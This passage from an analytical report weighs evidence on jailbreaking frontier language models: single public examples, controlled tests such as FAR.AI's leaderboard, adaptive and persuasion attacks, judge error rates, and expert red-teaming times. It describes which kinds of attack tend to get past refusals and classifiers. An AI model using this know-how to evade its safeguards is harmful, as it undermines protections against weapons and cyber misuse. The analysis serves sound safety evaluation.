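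xAI's models nevertheless became much harder to break with the same prompt. In autumn 2025, Grok 4 had been among the models that failed most reliably. In the later tests it gave harmful answers to 20 of the 179 requests, and the newer Grok 4.5 gave one. xAI may have acted on the report or improved its safeguards for other reasons, and it has not confirmed either. The silence left Barton-Cooper unable to tell whether anyone had read his message.

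### What one example can establish

A verified harmful answer proves that a failure is possible, which refutes any claim that a model never gives such answers. Developers no longer make that claim. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. A single example is weak evidence that Anthropic missed that goal, because the goal concerns how much effort an attack takes and how far it spreads.

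A screenshot of a jailbreak doesn't show how many attempts the attacker made, and with enough attempts even an unreliable technique will probably produce a success to post. The same selection happens across people when many users try to break a new model and only those who succeed post about it. Even an honest report of success on a single attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level.

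Barton-Cooper's counts considerably narrow the range of plausible success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older Claude in his test, answered all 179 requests. If those requests are a fair sample, the jailbreak's true success rate on that model is at least about 98%. The newer Claude models answered none, but the true rate for this prompt could still be as high as about 2%, and the result doesn't show how those models would respond to other prompts.

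The effort behind a jailbreak is also hard to judge from outside. Pliny has long experience, so a technique that seems quick when Pliny uses it may take someone else longer. Barton-Cooper's two or three hours don't include the weeks he had already spent building the tool for another purpose. But once he had the prompt, anyone could have reused it with no technical skill, which matters more for misuse than the effort he put in.

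The harm an answer can do depends on whether it is correct and whether it adds anything to what the attacker could already find. Barton-Cooper's automated judge scored how specific and convincing each answer was, which doesn't establish either. A biologist at SecureBio read some of the biology answers from Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok models. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the biologist judged that the models had still given extensive, usable detail on topics with a high risk of misuse. Most readers of a screenshot don't have the expertise to judge this.

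Some answers also have nothing to do with the jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper sent the same 179 requests without it, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15, nearly always with a note that the information was already well documented in public. It answered none with the jailbreak. If someone had posted one of those 15 answers and credited a jailbreak, many readers would have believed it.

Barton-Cooper had only indirect evidence of which layer failed. He counted empty replies, which suggest that a filter outside the model stopped the answer. With reasoning switched on, Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for any of the 179 jailbreak attempts, so its result probably reflects Meta's filters and is weak evidence about its refusal training. Roughly half the requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 got empty replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and still gave no harmful answers. Its refusal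 training may be the reason, unless a filter was sending a short written refusal in place of the model's answer.

### What a useful report contains

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the main developers. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since local laws differ. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

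In Barton-Cooper's test, a model's name was not nearly enough to predict the results. Claude answered all of the requests or none, depending on the version. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests with reasoning switched off and 24% with it on.

A reader who wants to weigh the evidence needs more than a developer who wants to repair the flaw. A report that serves both would give:

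- the exact model and version, the date, and whether another model could have written the answer
- the access route (the company's website, its programming interface or another firm's product), the user's location and settings such as reasoning
- the number of requests and attempts, including the failures
- the model's response to the same request without the jailbreak
- who checked the output and whether they know the subject
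- a comparison with what public sources and weaker models offered at the time
- any evidence of which safeguard failed
- whether anyone else has reproduced the result

The date of an example matters for judging harm as well as for repairs. Anthropic's proposal for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks measures capability gain, which is what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available to an attacker at the time. The same output can be alarming one year and trivial a few years later. The proposal also lowers the score when only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, which a screenshot of the best answer doesn't show.

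Almost everything on the list can go into a public report without the prompt. Replication requires someone else to have the prompt, but a developer or government institute can receive it privately.

The table below compares Pliny's claim, as SecurityWeek reported it, with Barton-Cooper's published results.

| Fact needed | Pliny's claim about Fable 5 | Barton-Cooper's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Named, but Anthropic says another source produced some outputs | Given for all 23 models |
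| Access route and settings | Not reported | Programming interface, with exact settings |
| Number of attempts | Not reported | One run of 179 requests for each model and setting |
| Same request without the jailbreak | Not reported | Tested |
| Expert check | None reported apart from Anthropic's own review | One biologist, for some of the biology answers |
| Comparison with public information | By Anthropic only, which found no meaningful gain | Not systematic |
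| Layer that failed | Disputed | Indirect evidence from empty replies |
| Replication | None reported | No independent run of the same prompt reported |

Pliny's claim lacks much of the information on this list, but that is not evidence that the claim is false. The most reasonable reading is that Fable 5's trained refusals sometimes failed under pressure, which Anthropic more or less accepted in its reply. There is no good public evidence that the model's classifiers also failed.

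Barton-Cooper's report gives strong evidence of how often the jailbreak worked and weaker evidence of how much harm the answers could do. It was already a small controlled test, since it used a fixed set of requests and a comparison condition. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by his co-author Adam Gleave, separately found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. This makes the general weakness more credible, though it doesn't confirm Barton-Cooper's exact figures.

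### Why single examples still count

Even a badly documented example can be valuable because it appears quickly. Pliny's claim came within days of Fable 5's release, before anyone could have finished a careful independent study. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers can't find every serious flaw themselves, particularly when people use their systems in unexpected ways. Outsiders are far more numerous and bring different expertise and new approaches.

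A public post also takes only minutes and reaches all the affected companies, along with their customers and governments. Organisations that receive private reports don't pass them on by default, as Longpre and colleagues found, so someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to tell each company separately. Barton-Cooper spent months doing this. But public posts also reach attackers, and Longpre and colleagues warn that people sometimes post jailbreaks irresponsibly.

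The best argument for single examples is their independence. A developer decides which of its own tests to publish and how severe to rate a reported flaw, but an outsider who hasn't agreed to keep quiet can publish what the developer would prefer to leave out. Barton-Cooper's decision to go public revealed that some companies had kept releasing models without fixing a weakness he had tried to report.

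Separate examples can also support each other. Shortly after Barton-Cooper's discovery, Pliny, working independently, published a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that relied on a similar weakness. When unrelated people find the same weakness, it is less likely to be a quirk of one prompt or model, and someone with worse intentions is more likely to find it too.

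## Controlled tests: how success is measured and how models compare

In a controlled test, researchers choose the requests, attacks and settings in advance and count failed attacks as well as successful ones. People who post single examples rarely do this. The result is usually an attack success rate, which depends heavily on what the researchers count as a harmful answer and as an attempt, so two careful tests of the same model can produce very different rates.

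### Judging whether an answer is harmful

The easiest way to measure a jailbreak's success is to count every reply that isn't a refusal. This overstates the harm, because a model can agree to help and then write something vague, wrong or off topic. In 2024 the benchmark StrongREJECT instead scored replies on how specific and convincing they were. Zhu, Wang and colleagues recount in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that many published attacks turned out to produce answers that appeared to comply but were worse than the model's answers to harmless requests.

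Large tests use language models as judges because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. FAR.AI measured how often its own judges made mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe three automated checks: how fully an answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

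Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who were not experts in the weapons concerned, labelled 600 answers and disagreed with the automated judges on 84. When the team relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts, it reversed 18 of its labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors were the team's mistakes. After these corrections, the judges had wrongly classed 2.3% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including a third of those in biology.

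Errors of this size distort high and low success rates in opposite directions:

measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

If an attack works half the time, such judges give a success rate of about 39%. If it works 1% of the time, they give about 3%, and three quarters of the successes they count are mistakes. These errors make weak models look more robust than they are and robust models look less so. The exact error rates may not hold across FAR.AI's whole test, because the team chose much of its sample to balance answers the judges had passed against answers they had failed.

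A second round of judging removes many false successes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). One judge model scored the answers during the attack. Three other judge models, from different companies, then rechecked every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least two of them rated it harmful. The second round can't recover harmful answers that the first judge missed. Neither Franco nor FAR.AI checked whether the instructions in the harmful answers would have worked.

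### One attempt or a hundred

A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Real attempts are rarely fully independent. Suppose an attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but repeating a request 100 times doesn't help the attacker. Testers can distinguish this from an attack that has a 2% chance of working on every request only if they repeat each request and report the results per request as well as per attempt.

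In a public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. Many of the others may have sent just a few messages, but differences in skill probably also played a part.

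Repeating a dangerous request is sometimes enough to get a harmful answer without a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent four models 360 dangerous requests in plain form, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Half the requests stated a harmful aim, and no model answered any of those. The other half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of these 180, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

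A success rate per attempt also leaves out the risk that repeated attempts will cost the attacker the account.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got biological weapon information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. Gray Swan estimates a 2.9% chance that a single attempt at biological misuse succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra. The thirtyfold difference between these rates is not a reliable measure of how much safer Astra is than the worst chatbot in Cisco's test. One test may have used much more dangerous requests or much stronger attacks, and the judges may differ in how much detail they require before they call an answer harmful.

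The same test can give different results on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Developers can change a model or its filters without changing its name, so a reported success rate should include the date of the test.

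Comparisons between models are much more reliable within a single study that uses the same requests, attacks and judges for every model, though they still don't show which safeguard caused a difference in results.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still capable

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model worse at the task. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues called this loss the jailbreak tax. They tried eight attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. According to Zhu and colleagues, the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. If the loss had stayed that high for some attacks, developers could have considered the danger somewhat smaller.

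Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, repeated the exercise on newer Claude models with 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had aimed them at Anthropic's deployed safeguards. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss relative to the model's normal score:

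relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbreaks lowered the benchmark scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%, and its jailbroken scores were still higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's normal scores on every benchmark.

Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that disguised text with ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku could not. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023, the more capable model is vulnerable to more of these attacks and gives better answers when they succeed.

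Jailbroken models lost more performance on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, a few of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still make a model considerably worse at long projects.

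These results come from one family of models answering harmless multiple-choice questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume the losses would be similar on dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but one automated attack evaded them on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This advice is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's own interest.

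### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 on the same attacks. They collected 67 simple techniques, mostly from public sources. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 in each area. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per area and dropped it for that model and area if it failed on more than half. Combinations that passed went through a second screen of 24 requests, and those that passed again were tested on all 72. The team called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one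 area. The judges missed so many harmful answers that, if their errors were spread evenly, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to be measured at 75%.

| Result | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
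| Average cost per universal jailbreak found at random | None found | None found | $278 | $58 |
| Estimated cost of finding a first one, outside biology | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | $307 to $581 | $102 to $206 |
| Estimated cost of finding a first one, in biology | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Plain chemistry requests blocked before the model wrote anything | 100% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 38.9% |
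| Plain biology requests blocked before the model wrote anything | 100% | 90.3% | 98.6% | 82.0% |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The two methods mostly succeeded in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

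The cost figures measure different things. The $58 for Grok is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The higher estimates are for an attacker who needs only one and stops after finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before success

This imaginary attacker tests each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also accounts for combinations that use nearly the same idea. Changing these assumptions changed the dollar amounts but never the models' ranking. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real costs. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures effort in hours of expert work, as Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*.

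FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the full report, a jailbreak needed to work in only one area to count, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a figure of $24 for cyberattacks, which is the average cost per jailbreak found. The estimated cost of finding a first one is $206.

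### Filters, refusals and recognising harm

The leaderboard ranks whole systems, but FAR.AI's figures for blocked requests, which cover only requests sent without a jailbreak, give some clues about refusal training. With Fable 5, the provider's system blocked every such request before the model could write anything, so Fable's perfect score is good evidence that Anthropic's filters work but almost no evidence about the model's trained refusals.

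Filters probably also explain why Grok and Gemini did so much better in biology than elsewhere. Both systems blocked most plain biology requests before they reached the model, while Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other areas. Gemini's chemistry result is therefore unusually informative about refusal training, because nearly all the plain requests reached the model. It gave no harmful answers to the 72 requests, even after ten tries at each. But some random combinations of public techniques got harmful answers to at least three quarters of them. Gemini had learned to refuse these requests, but its refusals did not hold once the wording changed. Any filter on its answers also failed.

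GPT-5.6 Sol let through almost as many chemistry requests, but testers found no universal jailbreak. Its trained refusals may have prevented one, but in OpenAI's own test of Sol on cybersecurity tasks, the filters provided most of the protection.

A model might also answer because it doesn't realise that a request is dangerous. To check, FAR.AI asked each model to label all 360 requests as harmful or safe. Grok 4.5 labelled one explosives request as safe, and every other label was "harmful". FAR.AI also counted blocked or refused labelling attempts as "harmful", so Fable's perfect score may be largely due to blocking. The results make it unlikely that Grok and Gemini answered because they didn't know the requests were dangerous. But the labelling used the plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the models still recognised the harm inside a jailbreak. Studies of open models found that some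 jailbreaks suppress the signal for harm, while others suppress only the signal for refusal.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out what FAR.AI thinks every frontier model should withstand. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals.

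Failing the standard is therefore more informative than passing it. A developer whose model fails can't argue that the problem has no known solution, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to methods the standard leaves out. FAR.AI excluded all attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale.

The comparison has other limits. Experts disagreed about whether some of the chemistry and explosives requests had legitimate uses. FAR.AI ran the first screen of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and the other two models at high effort. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in effort can't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Anthropic told WIRED that the findings reflected its investment in safeguards, and Google said that it was constantly working to improve its own.

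### What zero successes in 1,000 tries implies

If a share *p* of all possible combinations were universal against a model, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 possible combinations are universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ *n* after zero successes in *n* tries.

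But 0.3% of more than 100 million combinations is over 300,000, so the sample could have missed hundreds of thousands of universal ones, or there may be none. The test does show that an attacker who picks combinations at random should expect a long search.

The $14,200 figure, which comes from the same calculation, is a lower limit on the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. The limit also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had drawn 10,000 combinations and still found nothing, it would have been about ten times higher with no change in the models. The table therefore gives the same figure for Fable 5 and for Grok 4.5 in biology, but this doesn't mean that the two are equally secure.

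The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to the expert's 500 combinations, because they weren't a random sample. Their failure is still reassuring, since the same list worked so often on Grok and Gemini. But finding no universal jailbreak doesn't rule out harmful answers, because a combination that worked on 60% of the requests in one area would have counted as a failure. An attacker with one particular goal may need only a few answers.

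### Attacks that adapt, and ordinary persuasion

Franco tested some of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. In June 2026 he used an open model with no safety restrictions to attack Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered a much broader range than FAR.AI's, from malware and child exploitation to copyright infringement and bad medical advice. The table gives the successes that the panel of three judges confirmed.

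| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewordings, guided by the replies | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| Repeated rewording after each refusal | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| Persuasive rewording that ignores the replies | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Mostly fixed disguises and templates | 85 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

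Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones, but the percentages exaggerate the gap. Franco counted a whole guided search, with its many prompts, as one attempt. He counted each of the six fixed disguises as a separate attempt, so every request appears six times in the last row. The fixed disguises had 85 successes against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 1.1% of requests, assuming each success was on a different request. Even compared with that figure, the guided search succeeded about ten times as often.

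Fixed disguises worked poorly, which suggests that developers have closed many of the gaps that Wei and colleagues found in 2023. The attacks that still worked kept the language readable and changed the apparent purpose of the request. They usually succeeded within one or two rounds of rewording, and further rounds added little. If persistence alone could wear down any refusal, later rounds should have kept succeeding at a similar rate.

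Fable 5's results varied greatly by subject. The guided search succeeded on 0.4% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.4% against Opus 4.8. It succeeded on 13.7% of child safety requests and 10.2% of requests about hate speech, harassment and similar subjects, nearly as often as against Opus. Anthropic had built new classifiers for Fable's cybersecurity risks, so those filters probably explain the pattern more than better refusals in general do. Franco doesn't say whether the classifiers were active on the commercial gateway he used, or whether any Fable requests passed to Opus 4.8. A fault also stopped one of the Fable campaigns about halfway through the subjects, so the second row of the table is not a like-for-like comparison.

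Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 support "breakable", but "reliably" is too strong for an attack that fails on about 94% of requests. His results are compatible with FAR.AI's because he searched for a new wording for each request, while FAR.AI looked for one technique that works on nearly all requests in an area. Many of Franco's searches could succeed against Fable 5 even if it has no such universal jailbreak.

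Persuasion matters because it takes no technical skill. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) describes experiments by Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School and colleagues, including psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for his work on influence. They tested models from three leading developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to see whether tactics that sway people also make models comply with objectionable requests. Meincke says people can get past protections with basic persuasion techniques.

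This may be another case of competing objectives, helped by training text in which people give in to authority or flattery. It needn't involve any human-like psychology. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the finding may not hold for the largest ones. In Franco's test, persuasive rewording worked on 3.7% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.5% of those to Fable 5, so a single persuasive prompt now seldom works on at least Fable 5.

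### Newer models

All four models on FAR.AI's original leaderboard came out before August 2026. Gray Swan's tracker covers newer ones, though it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds and doesn't count universal jailbreaks. In its tests of chemical misuse, attempts succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. In the November competition, attackers' success rate per message ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

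OpenAI's Astra still resists chemical misuse better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but repeated attempts would narrow its relative lead. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 76% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 99.7% chance against Gemini. The first success would take about 71 attempts on average against Astra and about 18 against Gemini.

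## Expert red-teaming and bug bounties

FAR.AI chose its techniques in advance so that it could compare four models fairly. A determined attacker can instead work out what went wrong after each refusal, change the approach and try again. Developers hire specialists to attack new models in this way before release, and government institutes do the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but British government experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of their tests of GPT-5.6.

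### How the exercises work

In a typical exercise, the developer gives the testers a version of the product, a list of requests that its policies forbid, and a rubric for deciding which answers count as harmful. The testers then look for a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden answers to several requests. It then tried the promising attacks on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks that require a model to reproduce or exploit real software flaws over many steps.

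Testers often see things that customers can't. Four private red-teaming organisations worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, through an interface that behaved like the product but also showed them the classifiers' decisions in real time and the chain of thought of the safety reasoner, the model used to decide whether to block an answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the same access, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. This access makes weaknesses easier to find, so a failed search is more reassuring, and an outsider would probably need longer than the testers did.

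Bug bounty participants get less access than expert red-teamers, but many more people can take part. Bounties leave few records of how hard the unsuccessful participants tried, so a participant's failure to find a jailbreak is difficult to interpret.

Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. AISI still found more despite that search and the private teams' work.

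### Time to a universal jailbreak

Red-teamers usually measure the strength of a system's safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that gets the model to comply with a high proportion of the requests its developer trained it to refuse.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The attacks reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to break. An expert broke one leading system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes using an attack that was already public. Breaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

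The table sets that comparison beside two others that Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, gave in a talk in December 2025.

| Comparison | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
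| Recent models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

Much of the confusion about how safe these models are comes from differences between kinds of request. Developers build extra defences for a few dangerous subjects, so a developer can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse in a system card while users post harmful answers on other subjects within hours of a release. AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people.

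AISI found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting manipulation. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The trend was slightly positive, but the makers of the most capable models probably also spend the most on defence, in which case capability alone explains even less. The competition tested AI agents, so this is indirect evidence about chat models, but it agrees with Wei and colleagues' 2023 prediction that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

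Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and a short calculation supports him. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If a single search took *T* hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search runs from:

*T* ÷ 3.69 to *T* ÷ 0.0253

The true average search time could be anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours for the system that took seven hours to break, and from about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours for the one that took ten minutes. The size of the fortyfold difference is therefore very uncertain, though the difference is unlikely to be pure luck. If both systems had been equally hard to break, the later one would have taken at least 42 times as long in only about one comparison in 43. The fact that the expert had to invent a new attack is better evidence of progress than the exact number of hours.

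Davies says that each time developers strengthened their defences, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A system that takes five hours to break this year may therefore be considerably stronger than one that took five hours last year. AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, although a novice could use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has shared.

AISI argues that strengthening safeguards is worthwhile even if experts always get through eventually, because it gives defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so less careful developers will eventually offer the same dangerous abilities. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which those abilities become cheap and widely available. To do this, they have to stop most attackers most of the time. Time to jailbreak measures how safeguards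 perform against the best attackers, so we can't use it to estimate how long the delay will last.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal cybersecurity jailbreak after six hours of expert work. It produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem in the version it received. Six hours is close to the seven that AISI needed for the stronger system in its earlier comparison. The difference doesn't show that safeguards have weakened, because such figures are uncertain and the earlier test covered biology rather than cybersecurity.

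OpenAI's other outside testing of GPT-5.5 had a more reassuring result. The company reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the final version would block new ones.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

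AISI achieved this against stronger filters. OpenAI had added activation classifiers and estimated that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The amount of traffic a system blocks is evidently a poor guide to how long an expert will need to jailbreak it. Most of that traffic probably comes from people who aren't adapting to the filters.

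Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concludes that jailbreaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic drew on tests by AISI, an outside bug bounty, its own red team and other external testers. This conclusion is a judgement that can't be converted into hours, so it can't show whether Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6.

Anthropic also reports a simpler test, in which it ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with the safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns in runs that could last 300. These were ordinary benchmark runs, so the result shows that the filters nearly always recognise open work on exploits, but it is little evidence of how they respond when someone tries to hide that work.

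0DIN, an independent bug bounty programme for generative AI, gives a less flattering account. It says it already had 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 when another researcher's bypass made the news in June. It tries every jailbreak that has worked before on each new model and counts those that still work. 0DIN has as much interest in a high count as Anthropic has in a low one. But both accounts could be accurate if the 11 jailbreaks were narrow, or if they produced material that Fable's new classifiers weren't meant to block.

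### What a failed search can show

Anthropic has published results from a much larger test of its constitutional classifiers, the family of filters on which it modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In early 2026, it reported that red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours against a new generation of these classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.

The rule of three, which set an upper limit on FAR.AI's results, can also be applied to hours. If the testers had a constant chance of success per hour, we can be 95% confident that the average search would take at least:

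1,700 ÷ 3 ≈ 570 hours

This limit is about 80 times as long as AISI's seven-hour search, but the comparison assumes that Anthropic's testers were as skilled as AISI's. If only a tenth of the hours came from people at that level, the limit for them falls to about 57 hours. The 198,000 attempts may also represent far fewer ideas, because at nearly two per minute, many were probably automated or small variations on one another.

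A new method can also make an old negative result obsolete. In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that got past commercial safety classifiers. Zhu and colleagues' automated attack also evaded Anthropic's current classifiers. The 1,700 hours are still good evidence that those classifiers were very hard to beat with the methods of the time.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI but not the institute

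FAR.AI's result for Sol and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because the two organisations searched in different ways.

FAR.AI tested fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, and its random sample was too small to rule out many universal combinations. AISI's experts could invent their own techniques, keep the parts that worked and change the parts the classifiers caught.

Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference, because the combinations that FAR.AI's own red-teamer chose also failed against Sol. But the red-teamer had to choose them in advance and couldn't revise them after seeing Sol's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also found that adaptive attacks were far more successful than fixed disguises.

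AISI's extra access must have helped as well, because its experts could see which attacks the classifiers had caught and adjust them accordingly.

The two organisations may also have tested somewhat different systems. AISI reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI before GPT-5.6's launch on 9 July, and OpenAI worked to fix them, so FAR.AI may have faced improved safeguards. This is probably only part of the explanation, because AISI expected similar jailbreaks to keep appearing after the fixes. A direct test would be to give FAR.AI's red-teamer a few days with the public product and permission to adapt. If that person also failed, AISI's special access or OpenAI's fixes would become the more likely explanation.

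For someone deciding whether to trust Sol, FAR.AI's result is reassuring about people who copy techniques from the internet, but AISI's shows that a skilled and well-informed team could get through, at least before launch.

### When the developer sets the terms

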